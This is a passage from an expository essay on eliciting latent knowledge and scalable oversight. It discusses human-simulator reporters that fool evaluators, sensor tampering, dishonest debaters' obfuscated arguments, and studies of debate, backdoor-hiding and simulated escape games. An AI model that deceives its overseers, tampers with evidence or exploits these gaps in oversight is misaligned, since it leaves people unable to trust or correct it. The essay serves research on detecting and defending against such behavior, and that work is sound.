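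People also have to evaluate every important aspect of a plan. If they forget to check whether the plan altered the logs that $A_1$ summarizes, $A_2$ could earn high ratings for plans that deceive its evaluators. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list what people should check while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by an early assistant would lead to larger ones in later agents or whether training could correct them.

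### Learning alongside the predictor

Christiano and colleagues think this work would most likely happen while the predictor is still training. Developers may have to train the predictor on increasingly sophisticated plans anyway, since it has to forecast what such plans do. In each round, the assistants could help people understand something new, and the operator could stage cases that depend on it. The predictor would learn from the resulting footage, and the reporter from the operator's labels. Leike and colleagues likewise expect that it may be better to train a series of agents together, so that each one practices on the kind of work it will have to evaluate.

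If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would push all three methods as far as possible and combine them with deliberately tricky cases. They think this may have a good chance of catching many dishonest reporters. They would also like to train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that it can't be sure what its human evaluators can detect.

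The same procedure might make the human operator unnecessary. An assistant that can design sophisticated plans and explain them honestly could presumably run the vault itself, and Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the procedure could produce an aligned AI that does so. If that AI protected the diamond as well as the original vault AI at a similar cost, the owner would have little reason to use the original. So a reporter is needed mainly if the assisted process can't match the original AI, and the predictor knows things that the assistants can't explain at a competitive cost.

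### From 100 known vulnerabilities to 140

The earlier illustration had 100 camera vulnerabilities that a person could think of. Suppose that the predictor can recognize 200, including all of those, and that AI assistance brings the number people understand to 140. The operator stages one theft with each of the 140 and labels every case correctly. Suppose also that the predictor detects each exploit, and that a thorough simulator finds every exploit that its model of human knowledge covers. The reporters would then make the following numbers of mistakes:

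| Reporter | 100 cases people could already stage | 40 new cases | 60 cases nobody can stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an unassisted observer who makes three checks | 97 on average | 40 | 60 |
| Thorough human simulator without assistance | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Assisted human simulator | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Direct translator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 40 new cases rule out the thorough simulator that defeated the unassisted operator. They also rule out simulators with part of the new knowledge. If a simulator knows $n$ of the vulnerabilities, with $n$ between 100 and 200 and the original 100 and then the 40 new ones coming first, its mistakes are

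$$\text{in training: } \max(0,\,140-n) \qquad\qquad \text{on the other 60: } 200-\max(n,\,140)$$

A simulator that knows 120 makes 20 mistakes in training, which lower its score on the labels. One that knows 170 makes no mistakes in training but would still miss 30 thefts later. It gets the same score on the labels as the direct translator and the assisted human simulator, which knows exactly 140.

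Even the direct translator's advantage over the unassisted simulator depends on careful labeling. If operators also accidentally caused 41 thefts and labeled the diamond safe in each, the direct translator would make 41 mistakes in training and the unassisted simulator only 40, all on the new cases, so training would favor the simulator.

The other 60 cases have no labels because nobody can design a theft around them, although anyone could recognize an empty pedestal. Developers could ask the vault AI to propose plans, then label whatever an inspection finds. This might add some cases, but in the worst case an AI that can find such plans can also fool the inspection. More assistance might let people label 160 or 180 cases in total, but Christiano and colleagues argue that people may still be unable to label the rest, because explaining what a predictor has learned could take much more computation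 than training it.

More assistance would also improve the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's discussion of human simulators assumes the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train the next, and so on. It concedes that a simulator this strong might be too slow or complex for training to select, or might answer every question correctly, but it thinks that showing either would take a new argument. In this example, if assistance reached all 200 vulnerabilities, the assisted human simulator would report every theft, and it would no longer matter whether training had produced it or the direct translator.

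## Whether AI help makes human judgments more accurate

In the example with 200 camera vulnerabilities, operators labeled all 140 of their staged thefts correctly. Suppose instead that the AI assistants had convinced them that one kind of camera exploit never works, and they recorded three successful exploits as failures. An assisted human simulator would match all 140 labels, including the three wrong ones. The direct translator would answer those three correctly but be marked wrong, so training would favor the simulator.

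Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the assistants are honest and effective, but anyone who used the strategy would be relying on that assumption. How accurate would the labels have to be, and how accurate are people when AI helps them?

### How few mistakes the labels can contain

Some researchers consider predictable labeling mistakes the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that a sufficiently powerful AI would fit its labels best by modeling the person who supplies them. Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic, reasoning that a training method that favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect would still favor it if the number of errors were small enough. They want to find such a method first, then see how many errors it tolerates.

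Even their illustrative target of one error in a billion labels would usually leave at least one wrong label in a dataset of that size. If errors are independent, the chance of having none is

$$\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^9}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

A 90% chance of an error-free dataset would require an error rate of about one in ten billion. Christiano and colleagues think that extremely careful people might get the rate down to one in a billion, but that taking such care over every label could cost too much.

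One remedy is to penalize fewer answers. If training rewards a reporter for matching exactly what a person would say, a reporter that simulates the person gains an advantage by matching even arbitrary word choices. Christiano and colleagues would instead generate a second answer to the same question and show a person both. The reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise, so an honest answer should almost never be penalized. The rule works badly for probabilities, because if the diamond stays in the room, a 10% forecast that it would stay isn't clearly worse than a 90% forecast. They suggest drawing many specific outcomes from the predictor and asking questions about each that have definite answers.

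People could also ask an AI critic to point out how their judgment might be wrong. If they become unsure, they leave the example unlabeled, which removes it from training but doesn't penalize the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will believe, since it can identify where the two differ. However, they concede in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated critic may be able to make people doubt anything. Such a critic would in effect choose which cases the reporter learns from. They hope debate or amplification would prevent this, with already aligned assistants protecting people from manipulation at each stage.

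The third remedy is the search for influential labels mentioned earlier. Developers set aside some cases in which the human simulator and the direct translator would answer differently. They then use the gradient of the loss to estimate which training examples push the reporter most strongly toward the simulator's answers. This works best if a few bad labels are the only thing preventing training from producing an honest reporter. If the two reporters would score equally well on perfect labels, removing the bad ones only makes their scores equal again.

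Training on fewer examples would make a higher error rate tolerable, but Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of reducing the number of examples favor the simulator. For instance, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn faster, but it can also reuse what the predictor has learned about how people think.

All of these remedies need someone to notice that a label is doubtful. In a debate, that is the opponent's job, but the opponent can fail at it even when both sides know the argument is wrong.

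### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about questions such as physics problems. The researchers blocked several tricks that dishonest debaters used. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, they added a rule that let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they found no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate.

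Their simplest example uses prime numbers. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without solving the much harder problem of finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range into smaller ones, so that almost every small claim anyone checks will be true.

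Suppose the full argument has 1,024 basic steps and one is false. A debate that reaches a single step through ten either-or choices will find the false one with probability 1/1,024 if the opponent has to guess. Checking 100 steps at random would find it about 10% of the time. The judge would see almost the same debate if an honest debater gave an equally long argument in which every step was correct, and a dishonest opponent insisted that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

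Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number case would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the fast test would be easy to find, while a factor would not. The physics debates worried them more because they saw no feature that reliably distinguished dishonest arguments from honest ones. They describe a method in which the dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, defends that claim, and then repeats the process. After ten such claims for a wrong answer, about five would be false, and together they could support almost any conclusion.

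Honest arguments in these debates could also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two that each had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. Where a judge had to decide, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

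They conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many. An operator could therefore trust some explanations that nobody could follow unaided, but these may still have to be small compared with the computation used to train the AI. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step, and the same may be true of a model that has learned from a lot of data.

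*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the debaters may be unable to write out the whole argument so that nothing stays hidden. The version a human can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when a version for another AI is quite short. Debate was supposed to avoid the need to write out the whole argument by examining only a small part of it.

### Putting a probability on every part

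The prover-estimator debate introduced earlier still examines only part of the argument, but it changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into parts, the estimator gives each part a probability, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. The prover then splits the disputed part further, until a person can answer the remaining question directly. At each stage, the prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator's earlier probability was, but the prover loses points if it is wrong about whether that probability was too high or too low.

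Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

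Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under two conditions. First, the prover has to know the answers to the questions it raises along the way. Second, the argument has to be stable. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more robust argument. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. With 60 studies, 40 would be positive, and overturning ten of those would remove the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each positive study has only a 1/4 chance of falling, but the conclusion always falls with them, so $\rho=4$. By comparison, consider the earlier argument that a plan is safe because fifty subsystems will all behave normally. If one of the fifty always fails, chosen at random, each fails 2% of the time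 and the conclusion is always wrong. Here $\rho=50$.

In a debate with $d$ levels, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. For three levels, this is 1/256 when $\rho=4$ but only 1/6,250,000 when $\rho=50$. The estimator's probabilities must be precise enough to detect a payoff this small, and in the proof its computation grows with the square of the precision. This contributes a factor of about 65,000 when $\rho=4$ and 39 trillion when $\rho=50$. The bound on computation also includes a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split, which is 128 for two parts and about ten billion for ten. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need much less computation, but they suggest that the method is practical only for robust arguments (those with small $\rho$) that have a few parts at each level.

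The conditions matter only for the honest prover. Even if an argument is unstable and nobody can answer its parts, the estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average payoff low. Developers can also tell from the payoff whether training has worked. This is the right way for a labeling method to fail, because the operator loses some true explanations without adding false ones. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability, so older accounts of these conditions may be wrong.

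Their theorem treats the answers that people give at the last step as correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), people can also make mistakes while checking. A person asks an AI to support selected details of a claim, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. If every check exposes a false claim at least half the time, whatever the AI does, then 30 checks bring the chance of accepting a false claim down to

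$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30}\approx 0.9\times10^{-9}$$

This almost exactly matches the illustrative target for labels. But a true claim also has to pass all 30 checks. If the person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim has only about a 74% chance of passing them all.

Such accuracy depends on knowing how likely a check is to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues get this probability from the structure of the task, for example by choosing at random which entries of a conference schedule to compare. Nobody can give similar odds for an inspection meant to show that no unknown exploit has affected the camera. Small checks are also harder for people in practice than in theory. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed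 widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### What people conclude after reading a debate

Experiments on AI assistance usually use questions whose answers the researchers already know, because they couldn't measure accuracy otherwise. The participants, whether people or AI models, only judge the answers. None of the four experimental studies described below tested whether AI help lets people design new scenarios or work out what happened in them. The results therefore apply only to the judging part of the operator's job, and only to questions that somebody could already answer.

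*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) is the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants in five experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, defending opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

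The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% mentioned earlier was statistically significant. A second group questioned a single AI that defended either the true or the false statement, a setup called consultancy. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This suggests that hearing an opponent improves accuracy, at least when the assistant is wrong half the time.

The gain from debate looks larger than it is, because the participants started below 50%. If the debates had led them to answer at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debates and 53 after. With that sample, the final figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so taken alone it isn't clearly better than chance. Another group read debates before discussing them with each other, and their accuracy rose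 from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That increase wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but it makes a modest real benefit more plausible.

Discussion itself did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. Combining independent judgments helped more. When several people's answers were weighted by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after. Operators who label cases in teams should therefore probably write down their answers before they talk.

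The study also provides a rough test of the idea that people should label only what they are sure about. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were correct. Judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 made up only 27.6% of the total, and 75.0% of them were correct. At that rate, about 2,500 of 10,000 labels would be wrong, while Christiano and colleagues would want fewer than one. These judges were non-experts who had read at most 600 words of argument, whereas an operator could take weeks and run experiments. Confidence is therefore informative, but it would have to become far more reliable before people could use it to select labels.

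Explanations can make human judgments less accurate when no opponent argues against them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. This fits the earlier result from Shi and colleagues, whose assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

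### Why debate helps some AI judges and not others

Developers would like AI models to do much of the judging, since people can't judge a billion cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also covers over 40 experiments with model judges, with mixed results. When the researchers gave the judges no particular starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

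Some judges used the debates to defend what they already believed. When instructed to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement only 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Larger panels didn't solve the problem. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, so the mix of models may matter more than the size of the panel.

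Five months earlier, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had found clearer benefits. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution. The baseline was consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. Programs or stored answers determined whether each solution was correct.

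Elasky and colleagues measured success with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.41, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

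In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation makes sense, because a critic that knows no more than the judge can add little, and a judge that doesn't check the criticism can't tell whether it is good.

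Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the rate of wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This is encouraging for labeling, where a confident wrong label is worse than a missing one. Almost all of the benefit came from the first criticism, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If this also holds for human operators, a single independent critique might be enough, and it would take much less work than a full debate.

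Several differences in design could explain why the October study was less favorable to model judges. One debater in that study always had to defend the false statement, so the judge learned nothing from the disagreement itself. The critic in the study by Elasky and colleagues was free to agree, which made its disagreement informative. The critic could also point to an input on which the program failed, and the judge could check this by tracing through the program. A judge reading competing claims about the history of supersonic flight has no comparable test. Some of the models in the October study were also right about 85% of the time before the debate, which left less room for improvement.

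Access to evidence may also explain some of the older disagreements. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has often helped when debaters could quote from a text the judge hadn't seen, and has helped less when the judge could see everything. The vault seems closer to the first situation because the predictor has information that people lack. But unlike a question about a text, which a quotation can settle, a claim about the predictor's internal computation still needs some independent check. An assistant is therefore more useful if it identifies which chip the operator should inspect than if it only reports the predictor's conclusion.

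*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative alternative to debate. Two strong models that disagreed about a difficult multiple-choice question looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer. The study's main result is that this procedure achieved an average accuracy of 62.1%, 12.9 percentage points higher than the 49.2% achieved by a debate in which neither side could change its answer.

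How much debate and collaboration appear to help depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two strong models was initially right, so a judge choosing between their answers at random would have been correct half the time. Debate did no better than that. When the judge saw two independent explanations without any discussion, it was right in 57.0% of cases, about five points less than with collaboration. The better model in each pair was right in 64.6% of cases by itself. The judge working alone was right in only 19.6%, but it had to choose among all the available answers.

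The judge also contributed very little, adopting the strong models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and recognize the risk that both may agree on a wrong answer. Collaboration might therefore be a good way for honest assistants to pool what they know, but it offers hardly any protection against dishonest ones. An operator who accepted every consensus would also copy any mistake the assistants shared into the labels.

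### When the AI is much more capable than its judge

The studies so far compare models or procedures at roughly fixed differences in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the difference grows. Language models played four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this. The games were a debate in which a judge had to find the right answer, the party game Mafia, a simulated escape from an AI company, and a game in which one model hid a backdoor in a program and another looked for it.

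They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If two players' ratings for a particular game differ by 400 points, the weaker one should win about one game in eleven:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{400/400}}\approx 0.09$$

Engels and colleagues also used a public ranking of chatbots to estimate each model's general ability, then fitted lines relating it to skill in each game. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The rate for debate is higher partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games.

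The trend in the debate game is more encouraging than the estimate itself. Judges with greater general ability made better decisions, but more able debaters weren't noticeably better at misleading them. If this held, better assistants wouldn't necessarily make human judges less accurate. However, the models were only instructed to argue, not trained to win. Training assistants through debate would directly reward them for finding whatever persuades the judge.

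The backdoor game comes closest to building a scenario. A model designs hidden tampering without human involvement, and tests confirm that the program still looks normal but produces a wrong result on a chosen input. More capable models succeeded more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models. Engels and colleagues say that many backdoors were obvious to humans, so the game doesn't show how well people would recognize the kind of attack that worries Christiano and colleagues.

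Overseers could try to cross a large gap in smaller steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. The estimates above already assume the best number of steps. Every step has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time would all succeed only about 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that extra steps help when the overseer has the advantage at equal ability, but that a single step is best when the model being overseen has it. The assistants Christiano and colleagues have in mind would come from a similar chain. Even if each of ten steps were 99% reliable, the chain would fail almost 10% of the time, and the operator might not know which assistant had gone wrong.

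## The argument that training finds knowledge more cheaply than explanation does

Christiano and colleagues argue that the reporter could lack labels for some thefts even if the assistants are honest, the debates reach the right verdicts and every label is correct. They reason that explaining everything the predictor has learned may take too many resources, and they call this counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

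At each step of the predictor's training, gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, would affect the loss. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $\nabla L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and $\eta$ is the step size. The rule does not require the change to make sense to a person. After millions of steps, the network may contain an accurate model of how transistors fail, even though nobody stated a hypothesis about transistors.

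AI assistants could speed up and greatly scale up "doing science", in the broad sense introduced earlier, but people would still have to understand every change to their picture of the world.

### The six premises

The argument that Christiano and colleagues make has six premises:

1. Gradient descent gives the predictor knowledge that lowers its loss, whether or not people could understand it.
2. People with AI assistants learn only through steps that they understand.
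3. Some of the predictor's knowledge takes far more computation to explain to people than to learn through gradient descent.
4. A competitive method can't pay for these explanations.
5. A harmful plan may rely on exactly the knowledge that nobody has explained.
6. A reporter trained on the cases people can label may answer as the best-assisted people would, and so report that the diamond is safe.

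The premise that training takes less effort starts from the observation that science and gradient descent change a model of the world in unrelated ways. No argument or experiment corresponds to a single step of gradient descent, so there is no reason to expect both to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Either could take less effort for a given kind of knowledge. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest that if an AI discovered a deeper level of physics, people might work out how the new structures produce the familiar ones with less effort than gradient descent would need. They worry more about knowledge that consists of a messy web of correlations, for which people don't have good words.

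The argument requires only one kind of knowledge that takes few resources to learn but many to explain, and that is useful for deceiving people. It can hold even if science is efficient in general.

### Predicting how a protein folds and explaining why

Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They compare a more powerful future version with a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds the way it does, and find it very plausible that the second model would cost significantly more to train.

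The training signal is probably part of the reason. A developer can score a predicted shape by comparing it with a laboratory measurement. To score an explanation, somebody has to judge whether each step is true, whether the steps account for the shape, and whether a person can follow them. The predictor might also combine thousands of weak influences that would mean little to a biologist individually.

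Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which training large networks is the best way to understand biology. People would then know that the networks make good predictions, but they might know nothing else about them. This is an intuition, since Christiano and colleagues don't estimate the resources either model would need. Chess, Go and mathematics provide some evidence, because people have tried to learn from AI systems in those fields.

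The protein example also weakens the larger argument in one way, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape even if nobody can explain it. Someone who wanted to train an honest reporter about protein shapes could therefore label its answers without understanding folding. The example makes it plausible that explaining takes more work than predicting, but the lack of an explanation prevents labeling only when people can't check the result another way.

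### What a fixed budget leaves unlabeled

A small model shows how the costs interact. Suppose that gradient descent spends $t_k$ units of computation on learning knowledge of kind $k$. Assistants would have to spend $e_k$ to explain it well enough for an operator to stage and label cases that depend on it. Training the predictor costs $T=\sum_k t_k$, and a competitive method may add at most a fraction $\beta$ of that. Operators can then label a set $S$ of the kinds only if

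$$\sum_{k\in S} e_k \le \beta T$$

Let training cost 100 units in total and let the extra budget be 10% of that, or 10 units. The other numbers are equally arbitrary:

| Kind of knowledge | Cost to learn | Cost to explain | Labeled with 10 extra units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the camera's software | 50 | 4 | Yes |
| Memory errors from repeated access | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| An unknown effect in transistors | 20 | 400 | No |

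Explaining the software bugs and the memory errors uses 9 units. The remaining unit isn't enough to explain the transistor effect, and doubling the budget to 20 wouldn't add any labels. Explaining everything would take 409 units on top of the original 100, for a total of about five times what training the predictor alone requires. Almost all of those 409 units would go to the transistor effect, which accounts for only a fifth of the units used in training.

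Explanation can exceed the budget of 10 units even if it takes no more resources than training. If every kind of knowledge took as many units to explain as to learn, the budget would cover only a tenth of what the predictor knows.

However, the assisted process might replace the original training instead of adding to it, since it could produce an aligned AI that runs the vault itself. Developers could then use all 110 units for the assisted process. If explaining the transistor effect took 80 units instead of 400, explaining everything would take 89 units, which fits the budget only if the process replaces the original training. At 400 units, the process would exceed the budget either way. This may be why Christiano and colleagues make the stronger claim that assistants able to pass on all of the predictor's knowledge might need much more computation in total than the vault AI.

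Explanation could also become more expensive relative to training as AI improves. Suppose explaining everything costs 5% as much as training today, and each new generation of AI multiplies the cost of training by 10 and the cost of explanation by 20. Explanation would then cost 10% as much as training in the next generation and 20% in the one after. A developer who could spend at most 10% of the cost of training on explanation could afford the method today and in the next generation, but not in the one after.

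The model leaves out some factors that favor explanation. Facts build on each other, so people who understand memory errors might need much less help with the transistor effect. Explanations can also be reused, because a fact about transistors is true in every vault. If 100 developers split the 409 units equally, each would contribute about 4 units and stay within the budget. Sharing would help least with what the most advanced predictor had only just learned, because no other developer would need that explanation yet.

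### How much people have to understand

The premise that people learn only through steps they understand is stronger or weaker depending on what counts as understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, although nobody knows exactly how. An operator could likewise learn from repeated tests that a certain pattern of memory access freezes the camera picture, without learning the physics behind it. That would be enough to stage a theft and label it. The relevant effort is therefore that of finding out what an action does, which could be far less than the effort of explaining why.

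This reply works best for effects that are easy to trigger and look the same every time. It works less well if an attack depends on thousands of conditions that rarely occur together, because the assistants would have to find the right combination before anyone could test it, and people would have to recognize the result.

People could take this idea further and accept an entire model found by gradient descent in place of their own understanding. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a separate strategy. Their argument comparing training with explanation covers only models that people can understand in the ordinary sense.

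### Could people learn everything that gradient descent can?

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a builder might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how to show this. Whenever the builder asked whether people could learn about some feature of the world in a particular way, the breaker could answer "no", and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers.

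This rule puts the burden of proof on the optimist, and the breaker's "no" isn't evidence that real knowledge is like this. It also isn't enough for a builder to prove that people could eventually learn everything. The argument is about how many resources explanation takes compared with training, so a proof that people could catch up after a thousand years of assisted research wouldn't help.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* offers a more hopeful conjecture, that finding an explanation for a model's behavior takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The simplest reason to believe this would be that explanations are no larger than models. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters. If 175 billion parameters were also enough to explain why it connects the words "happy" and "smile", a random search for the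 explanation would take no longer than a random search for the model. Developers could then search for both together, extending the explanation a little whenever training changed the model slightly.

The Alignment Research Center rejects this simplest version, using the Game of Life as a counterexample. The game's rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but a regularity in how the cells behave might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Describing an arbitrary pattern of that size takes 250 bits, so an exhaustive search for it would take about $2^{50}$ (roughly a quadrillion) times as long as a search for the rules.

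Running the game can find such patterns with less computation. A glider, a small pattern that moves across the grid, can only cause a noticeable regularity if gliders appear fairly often. Anyone who spends as much computation examining random cells as the model spends simulating them should therefore find gliders too. This is why the conjecture counts the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it.

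The premise about explanation to people could hold even if the conjecture is true. A person couldn't read an explanation with 175 billion parameters, and the Alignment Research Center expects explanations that people can understand to be significantly harder to find. A computer might still use an explanation that large to check whether a forecast shows a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody tampered with the camera. That could get around the problem without teaching the operator anything. The Alignment Research Center says it has neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

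*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the same hope for larger networks. A trillion-parameter network would have a single explanation of roughly the same size, which developers would learn over the course of training.

Explaining a network as it trains could be far easier than explaining it afterward. In its more recent account of this research, the Alignment Research Center points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis could reveal more than which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a finished network were scrambled like this, explaining it could be hopeless, but someone who recorded each new structure as training added it might still understand the network. The researcher who describes this plan hopes the extra work would be manageable, but he says his colleagues don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of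 this kind.

This supports the earlier suggestion that the assistants should work alongside the predictor's training. But for explanations that people can follow, the premise that training finds knowledge with fewer resources is neither proved nor refuted. It seems likely that this is true of some knowledge, because training doesn't require a network to store what it learns in a form that suits people. It is much less clear how much of that knowledge an attacker would need.

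### Predictions without the relevant knowledge

The argument also takes for granted that gradient descent gives the predictor the knowledge that people want to extract. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a case where this might fail, using the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

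$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of $a$. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which equals $3\times 11\times 17$.

Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to look for a large prime with some additional property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. People knew the Fermat test long before they found better tests in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a better one automatically.

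A predictor could in theory be in a similar position. It might forecast a picture of a safe diamond through a computation that works equally well for real diamonds and fakes, and there might be no efficient procedure for telling the two apart. A direct translator would then have no knowledge of the difference to report, and even perfect labels wouldn't help, because there would be no efficient procedure for gradient descent to find.

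The Alignment Research Center calls this situation extremely weird, has no clear example of two different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently distinguish, and rules the problem out for sensor tampering. But it estimates only about a 20% chance that some general theorem is true. If the problem did occur, it would be worse than the one Christiano and colleagues describe, because they assume that the predictor has the relevant knowledge and that explaining it to people would take too many resources.

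### Spending more or waiting longer

The limit on the budget comes from competition between developers, not from anything about learning. If every developer agreed to spend slightly more than five times as much in total, the budget would cover the 409 units in the example as well as the original 100. Christiano and colleagues leave such agreements aside because they want a method that works even when developers don't cooperate.

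If explanation takes too many resources, debate and amplification may produce an AI that is safe but uncompetitive. The Alignment Research Center considers such an AI better than one that tampers with its sensors, but warns that a large enough disadvantage could still be catastrophic without coordination, since others might deploy the more dangerous system. A developer who can accept being slower may therefore be able to use the method even if the whole argument is correct.

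Waiting for cheaper computation is not enough on its own. The 409 units are about 41 times the extra budget of 10, so if the price of computation halved every two years, the explanations would fit into that budget after about eleven years. But competitors would also use the cheaper computation to train larger predictors, which would learn new things that needed explaining. Waiting works only if developers also hold back the predictors, or if people use the time to make explanation itself more efficient.

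Developers could also try to train a predictor that uses only concepts people can follow, which might greatly reduce the effort of explanation. However, if the most efficient way to make predictions involves unfamiliar concepts, such a predictor would be less accurate or cost more to train.

Even with an unlimited budget, people and their assistants might never discover every fact that a predictor can use, and they would still have only a finite number of labeled cases to train the reporter on.

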